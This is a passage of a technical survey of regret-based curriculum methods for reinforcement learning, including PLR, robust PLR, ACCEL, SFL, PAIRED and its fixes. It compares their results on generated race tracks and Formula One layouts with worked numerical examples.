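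It would still give the hard merge the same rating of 0 as the impossible one until the policy wins it once. So and colleagues therefore reserve part of the training for scenarios the policy has not yet won. In simulated robot tasks, their policies stayed safe in over 50% more of the challenging starting conditions than the best existing method. Some of that training must go to unwinnable scenarios, which seems reasonable in exchange for finding the hard ones.

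The impossible merge scores zero only once the network has learned to predict the crash. If the network still predicts 5 throughout, a return of −10 gives a mean absolute advantage of 15, a positive value loss of 0 and a MaxMC of −15 on the first attempt. The last two scores are safer here, but positive value loss can still be misleading on long drives. For example, traffic might seem to open up, giving a TD error of +3, before the car crashes fifty steps later, giving a TD error of −18. With typical settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the crash contributes only about −0.8 to the earlier step's advantage, which is therefore about +2.2. Positive value loss counts this as a better result than expected, even though the crash was unavoidable.

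### How prioritized level replay works

PLR needs only a generator that produces scenarios and a simulator that can load the same scenario again. Each episode has four steps:

1. The algorithm decides at random whether to replay a stored scenario or draw a new one.
2. The policy drives the chosen scenario and, in the original version, learns from it either way.
3. The algorithm computes the scenario's score from that drive and records when the drive took place.
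4. A new scenario enters the store, or buffer, if there is room. If the buffer is full, the new scenario replaces the one with the lowest chance of replay, provided that it has a higher score.

The chance of replaying a stored scenario depends on its score and on its staleness, the number of episodes since the policy last drove it:

P = (1 − ρ) P_score + ρ P_stale

The staleness weight ρ is between 0 and 1. P_stale is proportional to staleness. For P_score, the algorithm ranks the scenarios by score and gives each a probability proportional to (1/rank)^(1/β). The temperature β controls how strongly P_score favors the highest-ranked scenarios.

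With three stored scenarios, β = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the calculation looks like this:

| Rank | Rank weight | P_score | Episodes since last drive | P_stale | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.27 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.18 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.37 |

The lowest-ranked scenario is almost as likely to be replayed as the highest-ranked one because the policy has not driven it for eight episodes. Its score is based on an older version of the policy, and driving the scenario again updates the score.

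Ranking the scores discards their size, so one huge score cannot take nearly all of the probability. The drawback is that the top scenario still gets 55% of P_score even when the policy has mastered all three and every score is close to zero.

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel tested PLR on 16 video games with 200 training levels each, setting both the temperature and the staleness weight to 0.1. In the example above, these settings would change the chances to about 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, so the chances of the lower-ranked scenarios would depend almost entirely on staleness. Returns on new levels were 28% higher on average than with uniform sampling, but only when they used both scores and staleness. In mazes, PLR moved on to harder levels without any information about difficulty, though in one set it took about 4,000 updates to find a useful order. Later papers such as *Dreaming in Code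 for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still use the replay formula.

The size of the scenario space affects whether the policy sees the hard merge again. If there is a fixed list of 200 levels, they all stay on it, and staleness eventually brings back even those with a score of zero. With an endless supply of new scenarios, the buffer keeps only the highest scorers, so a merge that the policy has never succeeded at does not get in once the buffer is full. The policy will then see a similar merge only if the generator happens to produce one.

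### Why robust PLR trains on less data

Robust PLR changes step 2. The policy still drives new scenarios so the algorithm can score them, but it learns only from replayed ones. If half the episodes are new, half the simulated driving produces no training update.

Jiang and colleagues derived this change from what they call a dual curriculum game, which has two designers. One designer picks high-regret scenarios and the other picks scenarios at random. The policy learns from both, so it may give up some worst-case performance to do better in the random scenarios.

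This example adapts one from their proof. Two rare merges look identical from the ramp, but the gap is ahead of a lorry in one and behind it in the other. A committed policy guesses at random and earns 10 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A hedging policy also guesses, but more cautiously, and earns 5.2 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In ordinary traffic, the committed policy earns 0 and the hedging policy earns 2.6, which is the best possible.

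| Policy | Average return in each rare merge | Return in ordinary traffic | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Hedging | 2.6 | 2.6 | 7.4 |

The regret-based designer picks the rare merges, because both policies have their highest regret there. Suppose half the training scenarios are the designer's choices and the other half are random, nearly all of them ordinary traffic. The committed policy then averages a reward of 2.5 and the hedging policy 2.6, so training favours hedging. If the policy learns only from the designer's choices, the averages are 5 and 2.6, so training favours commitment, and the highest regret falls from 7.4 to 5. Many engineers would still prefer the hedging policy, since the committed one gets no reward in ordinary traffic, but the theory deals only with worst-case regret.

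The general theorem covers any two designers whose payoffs differ by at most B. If the first designer picks a share p of the training scenarios, an equilibrium of the two-designer game comes within 2B(1 − p) of an equilibrium with the first designer alone. In PLR, B is the difference between the highest and lowest possible expected returns, B⁺ and B⁻. At equilibrium, the policy's worst regret therefore exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

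2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

Here p is the share of training scenarios that the regret-based designer picks, and is unrelated to the success rate in learnability. The paper's notation is confusing because just after this result, and again in the description of REPAIRED, p means the opposite, the chance of using a new scenario. The inequality given with the result is also reversed. Any policy would satisfy it as printed, but the text and proof support the upper bound.

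If returns range from −10 to 10 and half the training scenarios are random, the bound is 2 × 20 × 0.5 = 20. This is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 20 on this scale anyway. If 95% of the training scenarios are replayed, the bound falls to 2. Robust PLR never trains on random scenarios, so p is 1 and the bound is 0, regardless of how many new scenarios the policy drives for scoring.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the regret-based designer maximizes true regret over all scenarios, returns stay within the stated range, and training reaches a Nash equilibrium. In practice, robust PLR uses estimated regret and can replay only scenarios the generator has produced. Jiang and colleagues note that they do not prove convergence.

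Training on less data worked better in mazes. After 250 million simulation steps, the robust PLR policy solved about 60% of attempts across eight kinds of test maze, compared with 50% for ordinary PLR, 40% for domain randomization, 20% for PAIRED and almost none for a minimax designer. With twice as many steps, which gave it as many updates as ordinary PLR, it solved about 70%. But the extra simulation takes time. In a robot simulator, Rutherford and colleagues measured 84 minutes of computing for robust PLR and 42 for ordinary PLR with the same number of updates.

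### REPAIRED and ACCEL

The quality of the generator's scenarios limits how well Robust PLR works. REPAIRED and ACCEL keep the replay buffer but produce new scenarios differently.

| Method | Source of new scenarios | The policy learns from |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Learned designer | New scenarios |
| PLR | Random draws | New and replayed scenarios |
| Robust PLR | Random draws | Replayed scenarios |
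| REPAIRED | Learned designer | Replayed scenarios |
| ACCEL | Random draws and edits | Replayed scenarios |

REPAIRED, which Jiang and colleagues introduced along with robust PLR, uses PAIRED's learned designer as the generator. The protagonist and antagonist each have a buffer of scenarios. When the designer builds a new scenario, both drive it without learning, and the designer learns from the gap between their returns. In the other episodes, each driver trains on a scenario from its buffer. Replay lets a driver return immediately to a useful scenario, whereas a learned designer changes its output slowly.

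In theory, the learned designer and the replay mechanism both maximize regret, so their payoffs are identical and B is 0. Under the same assumptions as before, an equilibrium of the game then gives a minimax-regret policy regardless of the share of replay. In the maze tests, REPAIRED solved about 40% of attempts, twice as many as PAIRED but fewer than robust PLR, which uses a random generator.

Random draws become less useful as the space of scenarios grows. Jiang's thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), adds that stored scenarios lose their regret as the policy practises them, so the buffer needs a steady supply of harder ones. ACCEL, which Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues describe in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), creates them by editing. After the policy trains on a replayed scenario, the algorithm makes a few random changes to it,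 such as adding or removing a wall in a maze. The policy then drives the edited version without learning from it, and the algorithm adds that version to the buffer if its positive value loss is high enough. Jiang compares this to evolution, with the buffer as the population and estimated regret as fitness.

Parker-Holder and colleagues started ACCEL from empty rooms and let the edits build up. In test mazes much larger than any in training, the resulting policy succeeded in 53% of episodes, compared with 25% for robust PLR. In a simulated walking task with eight terrain parameters, ACCEL achieved about 75% of the best possible performance, nearly three times that of robust PLR. Editing helped in both environments, and starting from simple scenarios mattered more for the walking robot.

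ACCEL assumes that a small edit changes regret only slightly. This assumption can fail in traffic, because moving one car forward a few metres may close the only gap and make a useful merge impossible. The value network has just been trained on the original merge, so it will probably still predict a good result after the edit. As in the earlier calculation, mean absolute advantage would then be high and positive value loss would usually be low. Because ACCEL uses positive value loss as its score, it has some protection against edits of this kind.

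### Which scenarios the scores select

Rutherford and colleagues checked what these scores select in practice. Their main test used a simulated robot that crosses a walled 11-by-11-metre area, guided by laser range readings. This task is closer to driving than a grid maze because the robot steers continuously and sees only part of its surroundings.

Rutherford and colleagues trained a policy with PLR and MaxMC, then collected 2,500 scenarios spread evenly over ten bands of success rate. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but it was so noisy that mastered scenarios often scored as high as half-mastered ones. They suspect that the value network is the cause, since it has to predict results from a partial view.

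They also compared the buffers during training with those of their own method, sampling for learnability (SFL). At regular intervals, SFL draws thousands of random scenarios, runs the policy on them without updating it, and keeps those with the highest p(1 − p).

| Method and score | Average success rate in buffer | Average learnability |
|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 84% | 0.02 |
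| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 0.01 |
| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 0.01 |
| SFL, learnability | 59% | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL mostly replayed scenarios that the policy had already mastered. The low learnability in PLR's buffers also means that few scenarios had intermediate success rates. If the average success rate is 84% and almost all scenarios have rates close to 0% or 100%, then roughly one scenario in seven was one that the policy nearly always failed. Some of these were probably impossible, since Rutherford and colleagues report that SFL's scenarios were solvable considerably more often than PLR's.

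Each resulting policy was tested on the scenarios it handled worst out of 10,000 solvable ones. SFL did better than PLR, ACCEL and domain randomization. Using learnability as the score inside PLR and ACCEL also worked better than using MaxMC, so the MaxMC score was a large part of the problem.

In another experiment, they ran SFL's procedure with the score 1 − p but allowed it to choose only solvable scenarios, which makes the score close to true regret. This did as well as scoring by learnability. When they removed the restriction, it did poorly because it chose unsolvable scenarios. Without a check on solvability, 1 − p is only a failure rate, and a minimax designer maximizes that rate. Regret worked as the theory predicts in this experiment, but only with information about solvability that a designer normally lacks.

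They also tried other scores that are zero when the policy always wins or always loses. Giving every scenario in between the same score worked less well than p(1 − p) but better than PLR and ACCEL. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from leaving out the two extremes, which removes both the impossible merge and the hard one.

SFL needs a clear definition of success, and Rutherford and colleagues tested it only in deterministic environments. It also needs many extra drives to measure p. These added only about 10% to the computing time in their robot simulator, which runs thousands of scenarios in parallel, but they would add more time in a slower driving simulator.

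### Later attempts to improve the scores

Monette and colleagues extend learnability, p(1 − p), to any reward by noting that it equals the variance of the returns when returns are either 0 or 1. For driving, this extension has a drawback when engineers grade crashes by severity. If an unavoidable crash earns −4 half the time and −12 the other half, its variance is 16, while the hard merge, which always returns −10, has a variance of 0. A designer that ranks scenarios by variance would therefore choose the unavoidable crash, whereas p(1 − p) is zero for both.

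Learnability can also be misleading in scenes with several learning cars. Koprulu and colleagues, who apply these scores to recorded traffic, define p as the share of cars that reach their goals. If five cars always succeed and five are always blocked, p is 0.5 and learnability is at its maximum, although there is nothing to learn. Rutherford and colleagues avoid this by computing p(1 − p) for each robot separately and adding up the values.

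Others have tried to improve on positive value loss. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for how badly a learned model predicts the next state, and proves a tighter limit on the gap between the score and true regret. The limit still includes a constant that the new term does not reduce. In the hard merge, if the model predicts every step of the crash correctly, the new term is zero and the constant must account for the entire regret of 20. *PACE* (2026) criticizes scores based on advantages because they inherit the value network's errors, and instead uses changes in the policy's parameters. When every crash matches the prediction, the advantages are zero and produce little change in the policy, so this score would probably also be low in the hard merge.

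*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* makes the most direct reply to Rutherford and colleagues. Its diagnosis is that positive value loss and MaxMC are low in unsolvable scenarios for the same reason that they are low in difficult ones, because both need a drive that goes well. The proposed replacement, maximized negative advantage, looks for drives in which the policy had good prospects and lost them. From step t, it looks n steps ahead and computes

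highest value along the way − value at the end

where "value" means the reward collected since step t plus the network's prediction of what is still to come, with the usual discounting. The score averages this over different values of n and over all the steps of the drive.

This reasoning assumes a deterministic simulator, in which another policy could repeat the same actions up to the most promising point and then drive as the current policy usually does. If the predictions are accurate, the best achievable return is at least as high as the highest value along the way. In the earlier example, the drive that ended in a crash started with a prediction of 3 and finished at −10, a loss of 13. The successful drive finished at its highest value, 10, so its loss was 0. Under positive value loss, the order was reversed, with 0 for the crash and 5 for the successful drive.

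In maze tests, the new score improved every environment design method that the researchers combined it with. Some of those mazes require the policy to fetch a key before it can reach the goal, a rare feature that makes a maze much harder. But a value network that overestimates the policy's chance of success can give an impossible scenario a high score, because the policy appears to lose a chance it never had. The researchers therefore set the score to zero for any scenario that the policy has never solved. This excludes impossible scenarios, but also solvable ones that the policy has not yet solved.

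## Generated race tracks and transfer to Formula One layouts

Jiang and colleagues tested robust PLR, REPAIRED and the earlier methods on driving as well as on mazes. They adapted CarRacing, a simple game that researchers use to train driving policies, so that a designer could generate the tracks. They tested the trained policies on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. Other researchers have since tested more methods, including a minimax designer, on the same 20 tracks.

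### The car and its reward

The policy's bird's-eye image shows only the nearby track, so a hairpin may not be visible until the car is close. The bottom 12 of the image's 96 rows are a dashboard showing the latest action and the return so far. Steering ranges from −1 to 1, and gas and brake each range from 0 to 1. The simulator repeats each action for eight time steps before the policy chooses again.

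A track consists of L tiles. The car earns 1000/L the first time it drives over each tile and loses 0.1 at every time step. If it covers a fraction f of the track in N steps, its return is

1000f − 0.1N

On a training track, which has a limit of 1,000 steps, a full lap in 600 steps earns 940, and a car that never moves earns −100. Covering 1% of the track earns 10 points, which is what the car loses over 100 time steps, so the return mostly measures how far the car gets. It can't be read as a lap time, because a return of 700 could mean 80% of the track in 1,000 steps or 75% in 500.

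This reward is dense, meaning the car earns it throughout the episode. A policy early in training that completes only the first straight still earns some reward, whereas it would earn none on a merging task that rewards only completion. There is no separate penalty for leaving the track, but the episode ends if the car strays too far.

### Drawing a track from 12 points

When the designer places its 12 control points on the grid, it can't pick the same cell twice, which keeps the points apart. The software then scales the points up to the size of the playing field and uses them as the control points of a Bézier curve. Every position on such a curve is a weighted average of its control points. With three points, the formula is

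B(t) = (1 − t)²P₀ + 2t(1 − t)P₁ + t²P₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the curve runs from P₀ to P₂ and bends towards P₁ without reaching it. If the points are (0, 0), (5, 10) and (10, 0), the curve is at (5, 5) when t is 0.5. The track generator applies the same principle to its 12 points, closes the curve into a loop and limits how sharply it can bend.

The generator's twelve control points can produce a hairpin or two, but they are too few for a Formula One circuit. Li, Varakantham and Li (2023) report in *Generalization through Diversity* that the Singapore circuit needs more than 20. The generator therefore cannot draw any of the test tracks, whichever points the designer picks. The test tracks are also longer, with step limits of 1,500 to 2,500. Jiang and colleagues left out the Japanese and Canadian circuits because parts of those tracks overlap.

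The term "zero-shot" may make the transfer sound broader than it is, since only the shape and length of the road change. The car, physics, view and reward stay the same. Random tracks also sometimes contain features of the real circuits, such as hairpins and parallel stretches of road, which helps explain why domain randomization worked fairly well.

### The 2021 scores

Jiang and colleagues trained each method ten times, for 5 million steps per run (40 million simulator steps counting repeated actions), and tested each run ten times on each track. They also tested AttentionAgent, an earlier policy that selects parts of the image to focus on. It had been trained for 8.2 billion steps, so only one run was available to test.

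| Method | Mean return, 20 tracks | Australia | United States | Lowest track mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | 534 | 692 | 381 | 228 |
| AttentionAgent (one run) | 477 | 826 | −192 | −192 |
| PLR | 408 | 545 | 243 | 84 |
| Domain randomization | 341 | 484 | 263 | 115 |
| REPAIRED | 293 | 414 | 120 | 7 |
| PAIRED | 19 | 100 | −119 | −119 |

Robust PLR's lead over the other training methods is far larger than the variation between runs. It beat ordinary PLR by 126 points even though it learned from only half of the simulated driving. Both methods scored tracks by positive value loss, so the gain came from not training on new random tracks. Training took about 18 hours on one GPU, the same as for domain randomization.

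These scores are well short of good driving, though. Given the tracks' time limits, a mean return of 534 implies that the car covered 53% to 73% of a circuit on average, so many attempts must have ended before a full lap.

The Australian and American circuits differ a lot in difficulty. In Australia, robust PLR scored 208 points more than domain randomization. In the United States, its lead was 118 points, and ordinary PLR did no better than domain randomization. AttentionAgent had the highest score in Australia and the lowest in the United States. Its American score of −192 means it used nearly all of its 2,000 steps and covered less than 1% of the track. AttentionAgent beat robust PLR on ten of the 20 circuits, but its failures on others lowered its average.

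The last column matters most for the theory, which predicts low worst-case regret rather than a high average return. A good driver could earn a similar return on each of these circuits, so the track with the lowest return is roughly the one with the highest regret. For most methods, this track was the Shanghai circuit, where robust PLR averaged 228 and domain randomization 115. Jiang and colleagues also recorded each method's worst return in ten attempts on each track. Robust PLR's worst return was higher than the other methods' on many tracks, including the difficult Russian and American ones, which supports the claim that replay makes a policy more dependable.

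The two methods with a learned designer did worse than random tracks. By the end of training, PAIRED's policies could not drive even the simpler tracks of the original game, because its designer exploited differences between the two drivers. *CLUTR* (2022) improved on PAIRED by giving the designer a learned representation of the tracks. Its returns on the Formula One circuits were 10.6 times PAIRED's under the standard regret objective and 82% higher than PAIRED's under a more flexible one. Its best version still scored 14% lower than robust PLR.

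Jiang and colleagues chose the training settings by testing policies on the Italian, German and Singapore circuits, which are also among the 20 test tracks. This overlap has little effect on the results in the table. Without those three circuits, the averages would be about 525 for robust PLR, 395 for PLR and 340 for domain randomization.

The staleness weight was 0.7, so estimated regret controlled only 30% of the replay probability, and the time since the policy last drove a track controlled the rest. Regret still had a strong influence because it also decided which tracks entered the 8,000-track buffer. But some of the benefit may come from returning regularly to a fixed collection of fairly difficult tracks, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of prioritizing tracks by regret.

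### Choosing tracks for variety

A regret score rates each track separately. If the policy brakes too late for hairpins, every track with a hairpin may score highly, and the buffer can fill with tracks that train nearly the same skill. Li, Varakantham and Li proposed choosing tracks that also differ from one another. Their method, DIPLR, compares what the policy does on two tracks, since two different sets of control points may require similar driving.

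For each track, DIPLR records which observations the car met and which actions it took. It then computes the Wasserstein distance between the two records, which is the least average change needed to turn one into the other:

W = (min E[d(x₁, x₂)ᵖ])^(1/p)

Here d is the distance between two recorded moments, x₁ and x₂, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing the moments of one drive with those of the other. Suppose p is 1 and the record contains only speeds. On one track the car spends half its time at 50 kilometres an hour and half at 100, and on another it spends half at 60 and half at 110. The best pairing matches 50 with 60 and 100 with 110. Each pair differs by 10, so the distance is 10.

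A track's diversity score is its distance to the most similar track in the buffer. DIPLR ranks the tracks by this score and by positive value loss, then combines the two rankings into one replay probability. On a plain track and three Formula One circuits, DIPLR did better overall than robust PLR and domain randomization, although those two were close to the best possible performance on the plain track and the Italian circuit. Across racing, mazes and a walking robot, Li and colleagues concluded that diversity alone helped more than regret alone, and that using both worked best.

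Li, Li and Varakantham (2023), in *Marginal Benefit and Diversity Induced Unsupervised Environment Design*, combined diversity with a learned designer. They replaced PAIRED's antagonist with a copy of the policy from before its last update, and the designer's reward is the current policy's return minus that copy's return. Their method avoided PAIRED's collapse on a plain track and on the Italian and German circuits. However, its reward measures recent progress rather than regret, so the reward is high on a track where the policy has recently improved a lot, even if it has nothing left to learn there and regret is zero.

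### Novelty against regret

Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2025), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, argued that DIPLR is wrong to compare a track only with those now in the buffer, because the track can differ from all of them and still repeat what the policy practised earlier. DIPLR is also slow because it compares every pair of stored tracks, which would take about 32 million comparisons for a buffer of 8,000.

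Their method, CENIE, instead compares each drive with a model of the policy's recent experience. The model is a Gaussian mixture, a sum of bell-shaped curves fitted to the observations and actions from recent training. A neural network first reduces each image to a short list of features. The novelty of a track is then

−(1/n) Σ log p(xₜ)

where p(xₜ) is the density that the model assigns to the observation and action at step t, and n is the number of steps. If the densities are around 0.1, the novelty is about 2.3. If they are around 0.001, it is about 6.9. The model covers only a moving window of experience, so a type of corner that the policy has not met for a long time becomes novel again.

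Teoh and colleagues added this score to robust PLR, giving novelty and estimated regret equal weight in the score-based replay probability. They trained every method five times for about 5.5 million steps and tested it on all 20 circuits. They left out ACCEL because race tracks are hard to edit.

| Method | Mean return, 20 tracks | Australia | United States | Lowest track mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
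| CENIE, novelty and regret | 553 ± 32 | 745 | 416 | 278 |
| DIPLR, diversity and regret | 499 ± 20 | 715 | 191 | 93 |
| CENIE, novelty only | 465 ± 42 | 616 | 363 | 281 |
| Robust PLR | 392 ± 28 | 574 | 155 | −23 |
| Domain randomization | 214 ± 115 | 304 | 173 | −35 |
| PAIRED | 105 ± 132 | 224 | 2 | −71 |
| Minimax designer | 99 ± 92 | 107 | −2 | −29 |

Novelty alone scored 73 points higher on average than robust PLR, the regret-based method, and beat it on 17 of the 20 circuits. More than half of the total difference came from Monaco, China and the United States, where robust PLR was weak.

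This margin, which Teoh and colleagues call significant, is less certain than it looks. The way they highlight the best results suggests that the ± figures are standard errors. If so, the difference is only about 1.4 times its own standard error. The baseline is a larger problem, because Robust PLR scored 392 here but 534 in the 2021 experiment, after a similar amount of training on the same benchmark. Compared with the 2021 score, novelty alone would have done worse than Robust PLR, and the combined method would have been only 19 points ahead.

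The reason for the lower baseline is unclear, but it may be partly that Teoh and colleagues describe ranking the tracks by score, while Jiang and colleagues made the replay probability proportional to the score itself. Comparisons within either table are therefore safer than comparisons between them. At most, the evidence shows that considering variety as well as regret probably helps on these circuits.

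Teoh and colleagues found that the method combining novelty with regret had as much total estimated regret in its buffer as robust PLR, or slightly more, even though it gave regret less weight. They attribute this to the value network predicting badly in unfamiliar situations, which raises positive value loss. Seeking novelty therefore also finds tracks with high estimated regret, but some of that estimate may reflect prediction errors rather than driving that the policy could improve.

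The novelty formula does not account for whether the car can succeed. In traffic, an unavoidable crash would count as novel until the policy had been through enough similar ones. This hardly matters on race tracks, because a car can get round almost all of them. Teoh and colleagues also warn that a novelty-based designer could keep choosing scenarios for random visual detail that is irrelevant to the task.

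*Curriculum Generation under Structured Parametric Environments for Robust Navigation Policies* (2026) also uses Car Racing, but it scores policies on its own 500 evaluation environments, so its figures are not comparable with those above. Random sampling averaged 557 on these environments, and a hand-made curriculum averaged 617. Five runs of another method, SPRL, ranged from 214 to 746, so chance could easily change the ranking of methods compared over five runs each. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026) compares variants of PLR, ACCEL and PAIRED on four-legged robots rather than Car Racing.

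### What a race track can test

These results show that the choice of training tracks can greatly change how well the same network drives on unfamiliar roads. They provide little evidence about driving in traffic, because the car is alone and never has to predict another driver, give way or find a gap. It also sees the road from above, so no vehicle could block its view. Samvelyan describes a two-car version, tested on the same 20 circuits, but the cars race each other rather than share a road, and the first to reach a tile gets twice the reward of the second.

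The tracks are also a poor test of whether regret filters out unwinnable scenarios, because the generator produces hardly any. It always closes the loop, spaces the control points apart and enforces a minimum bend radius. A car that fails to finish still earns reward for the part of the track it covers.

The minimax and regret objectives nearly coincide here. If a good driver can complete every training track within 1,000 steps, the best achievable return is always between 900 and 1,000, while the current policy's return can be anywhere from −100 to nearly 1,000. Suppose the policy earns 400 on a track where the best return is 960, and 500 on a track where it is 920. The regrets are 560 and 420, so the first track has both the lower return and the higher regret, and both objectives select it. The objectives can rank two tracks differently only if the policy's returns on them differ by less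 than 100 points.

Impossible tracks are therefore unlikely to explain the minimax designer's score of 99. PAIRED rewards its designer for regret, yet it scored 105 and did worse than the minimax designer on eight of the 20 circuits. This suggests that the problem is training a network to design tracks, which both methods do in the code that Teoh and colleagues took from Jiang and colleagues. The network has to learn to draw useful tracks while the policy keeps changing, whereas Robust PLR and its variants only have to recognise useful tracks among random ones.

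The gap between robust PLR at 392 and the minimax designer at 99 thus reflects differences in both the objective and the way each method obtains its tracks. A cleaner test would keep the replay buffer but score its tracks by low return instead of estimated regret. Teoh and colleagues did not include such a method, which would probably do much better than 99 on these tracks.

Invisible ice makes the same circuits far harder. In a later experiment, Jiang and colleagues set the friction of icy tiles to zero, so the car could neither accelerate nor brake on them. With ice on 20% of the track, average returns on the Formula One layouts were 332 for domain randomization, 323 for robust PLR, 363 for robust PLR with realistic training ice, and 393 for SAMPLR. With ice on 60%, all four averages were negative, ranging from −115 for robust PLR to −1 for SAMPLR.

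With ice on 80% of tiles, SAMPLR scored −111 and robust PLR −151. At the 2021 time limits, a car that never moved would average −195, so SAMPLR covered at most about 8% of a circuit and robust PLR at most about 4%. Some of these tracks may be impossible to complete, but the low returns of four trained policies don't prove it, because a perfect driver might pick up enough speed on the dry tiles to slide across the ice.

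## Why the learned track designer failed and what has improved it

PAIRED did worse than random tracks partly because its designer is hard to train and partly because of how it estimates regret.

### How the tracks became simpler

PAIRED's designer places one control point per step. Its inputs are the points placed so far, the step number and random noise, and it outputs a probability for each of the 100 grid cells. It gets no reward until the track is complete and both drivers have tried it.

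Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues traced the collapse in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*:

1. Early in training, the designer found tracks on which the antagonist did much better than the protagonist.
2. The protagonist never caught up, and its average return stayed below the antagonist's throughout training.
3. After about 2 million steps, the tracks became much simpler. The antagonist still did well on them and the protagonist did not, so the designer kept earning a reward.
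4. After 5 million steps, the protagonist could not drive plain round tracks. The antagonist found them easy, although it had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

Some invented returns show how PAIRED's score allows this.

| Track | Best possible return | Antagonist | Protagonist | True regret | PAIRED's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round | 950 | 900 | 300 | 650 | 600 |
| Several sharp bends | 930 | 350 | 150 | 780 | 200 |
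| Hairpins | 920 | 100 | 50 | 870 | 50 |

PAIRED's designer picks the round track because it compares the protagonist with an antagonist that can't handle hairpins either, so regret on the hairpin track appears to be almost zero. Both drivers then practise on round tracks, so the antagonist gets no better at hairpins and the estimate for them stays low. If the designer used the true regret, it would pick the hairpin track and would not be rewarded for a track merely because it suited the antagonist.

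True regret would therefore have removed the reward for simplifying the tracks, but it might not have taught the protagonist to drive, because a car that can't get round a circle may learn little from hairpins. The protagonist also failed on tracks it practised constantly, so the problem lay in its learning as well as in the track selection. Mediratta and colleagues treat this as an exploration problem, in which the protagonist had stopped finding better ways to drive.

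### What replay changed

In REPAIRED, if the designer starts drawing circles, the drivers' replay buffers can still hold earlier, more complex tracks for the protagonist to keep practising on. Jiang and colleagues found that replay restored much of the tracks' complexity, and REPAIRED scored far higher than PAIRED on the Formula One circuits.

Random tracks still did better than REPAIRED. REPAIRED's buffers can hold only tracks the designer has generated, and the designer's reward is still the gap in performance between the two drivers.

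The comparison with PAIRED is also slightly flawed, because REPAIRED's designer received a bonus for varying its choices, with a weight of 0.01, and PAIRED's received none. Jiang and colleagues tried both settings, so a bonus that small probably would not have prevented PAIRED's failure, but larger bonuses later made a big difference.

### Exploration and imitation

Mediratta and colleagues tried to repair PAIRED itself. They argued that its designer settles on a narrow set of designs too early. A standard measure of how varied its choices are is entropy:

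H = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each grid cell. If all 100 cells are equally likely, H is about 4.6. If the designer only ever picks among five cells with equal probability, H is about 1.6, and if it always picks the same one, H is 0. The exploration bonus adds a multiple of H to the training objective. On race tracks, the multiple was 0.1 for the designer and 0.05 for the two drivers, compared with 0 for all three in the original.

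Their second change addresses the gap between the drivers. Since the antagonist can already drive the track, the protagonist can learn by imitating it. The training loss gains a term for how much their choices differ:

L = L_PPO + c · E[D_KL(π_A ‖ π_P)]

Here π_A and π_P are the antagonist's and protagonist's action probabilities, and c is a weight, set to 0.5 for racing. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. If the antagonist brakes before a bend 90% of the time and the protagonist 50%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the protagonist learns to brake 80% of the time, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The algorithm compares the two in situations from the protagonist's own driving, so the protagonist learns what the antagonist would do in the places where the protagonist struggles. In a two-way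 version, the antagonist also imitates the protagonist.

| Method | Mean return, 20 tracks | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | −101 | −119 |
| One-way imitation | 129 | −68 | 29 |
| Two-way imitation | 220 | 117 | 185 |
| Exploration bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 113 | 294 |
| Exploration bonus | 498 | 180 | 325 |
| Robust PLR | 531 | 228 | 381 |
| Exploration bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 512 | 668 |

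The PAIRED and robust PLR scores match the 2021 results track by track, although the 2021 paper gave slightly different averages, 19 and 534.

The exploration bonus accounted for most of the recovery. Adding two-way imitation to the bonus gained another 143 points, but adding one-way imitation made the policy worse. The best combination beat robust PLR on every circuit except Mexico. Its lowest average on any track was 512, more than twice robust PLR's lowest.

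The experiments don't establish why two-way imitation worked better. One plausible reason is that an antagonist that also imitates the protagonist can't become much better than the protagonist can learn to be, which leaves the designer less to exploit. But if the two drivers become nearly identical, the gap between their returns is close to zero even on tracks that both drive badly. The best version of PAIRED may therefore estimate regret less accurately than the original.

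It is also unclear how much of the 641 is due to the designer, because the comparison includes no policy trained on random tracks with the same exploration bonus and imitation. Mediratta and colleagues note that an earlier method in which learners imitate one another had already improved robustness in randomized environments, so this control matters.

The new methods were also tuned more. The search ranges for the imitation methods allow 200 combinations of settings, and the choice among them depended on the same three test circuits as in 2021. With those three circuits excluded, the best combination still averages about 639.

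The third change replaced the learned designer with ACCEL's random edits but kept the gap between the two drivers as the score. Mediratta and colleagues tested this on mazes and a walking robot, not on race tracks. In one set of mazes, success rose from 21% with PAIRED to 50% with edits. The exploration bonus alone raised it to 52%, so a learned designer can do about as well as random edits if it keeps exploring. ACCEL with its usual score reached 61%.

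Imitation was less useful there. Combining either form of imitation with the exploration bonus did slightly worse than using the bonus alone, and two-way imitation without the bonus cut success to 11%. Imitation seems to help mainly when one driver has fallen far behind the other.

### Choosing the track and the rival together

PAIRED's antagonist drives the same track separately, so the two cars never meet. In a race, how hard a track is depends on the rival. Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, a method that extends regret to pairs of tracks and rivals, with this example of a policy's regret:

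| | Track 1 | Track 2 | Track 3 | Track 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Rival B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
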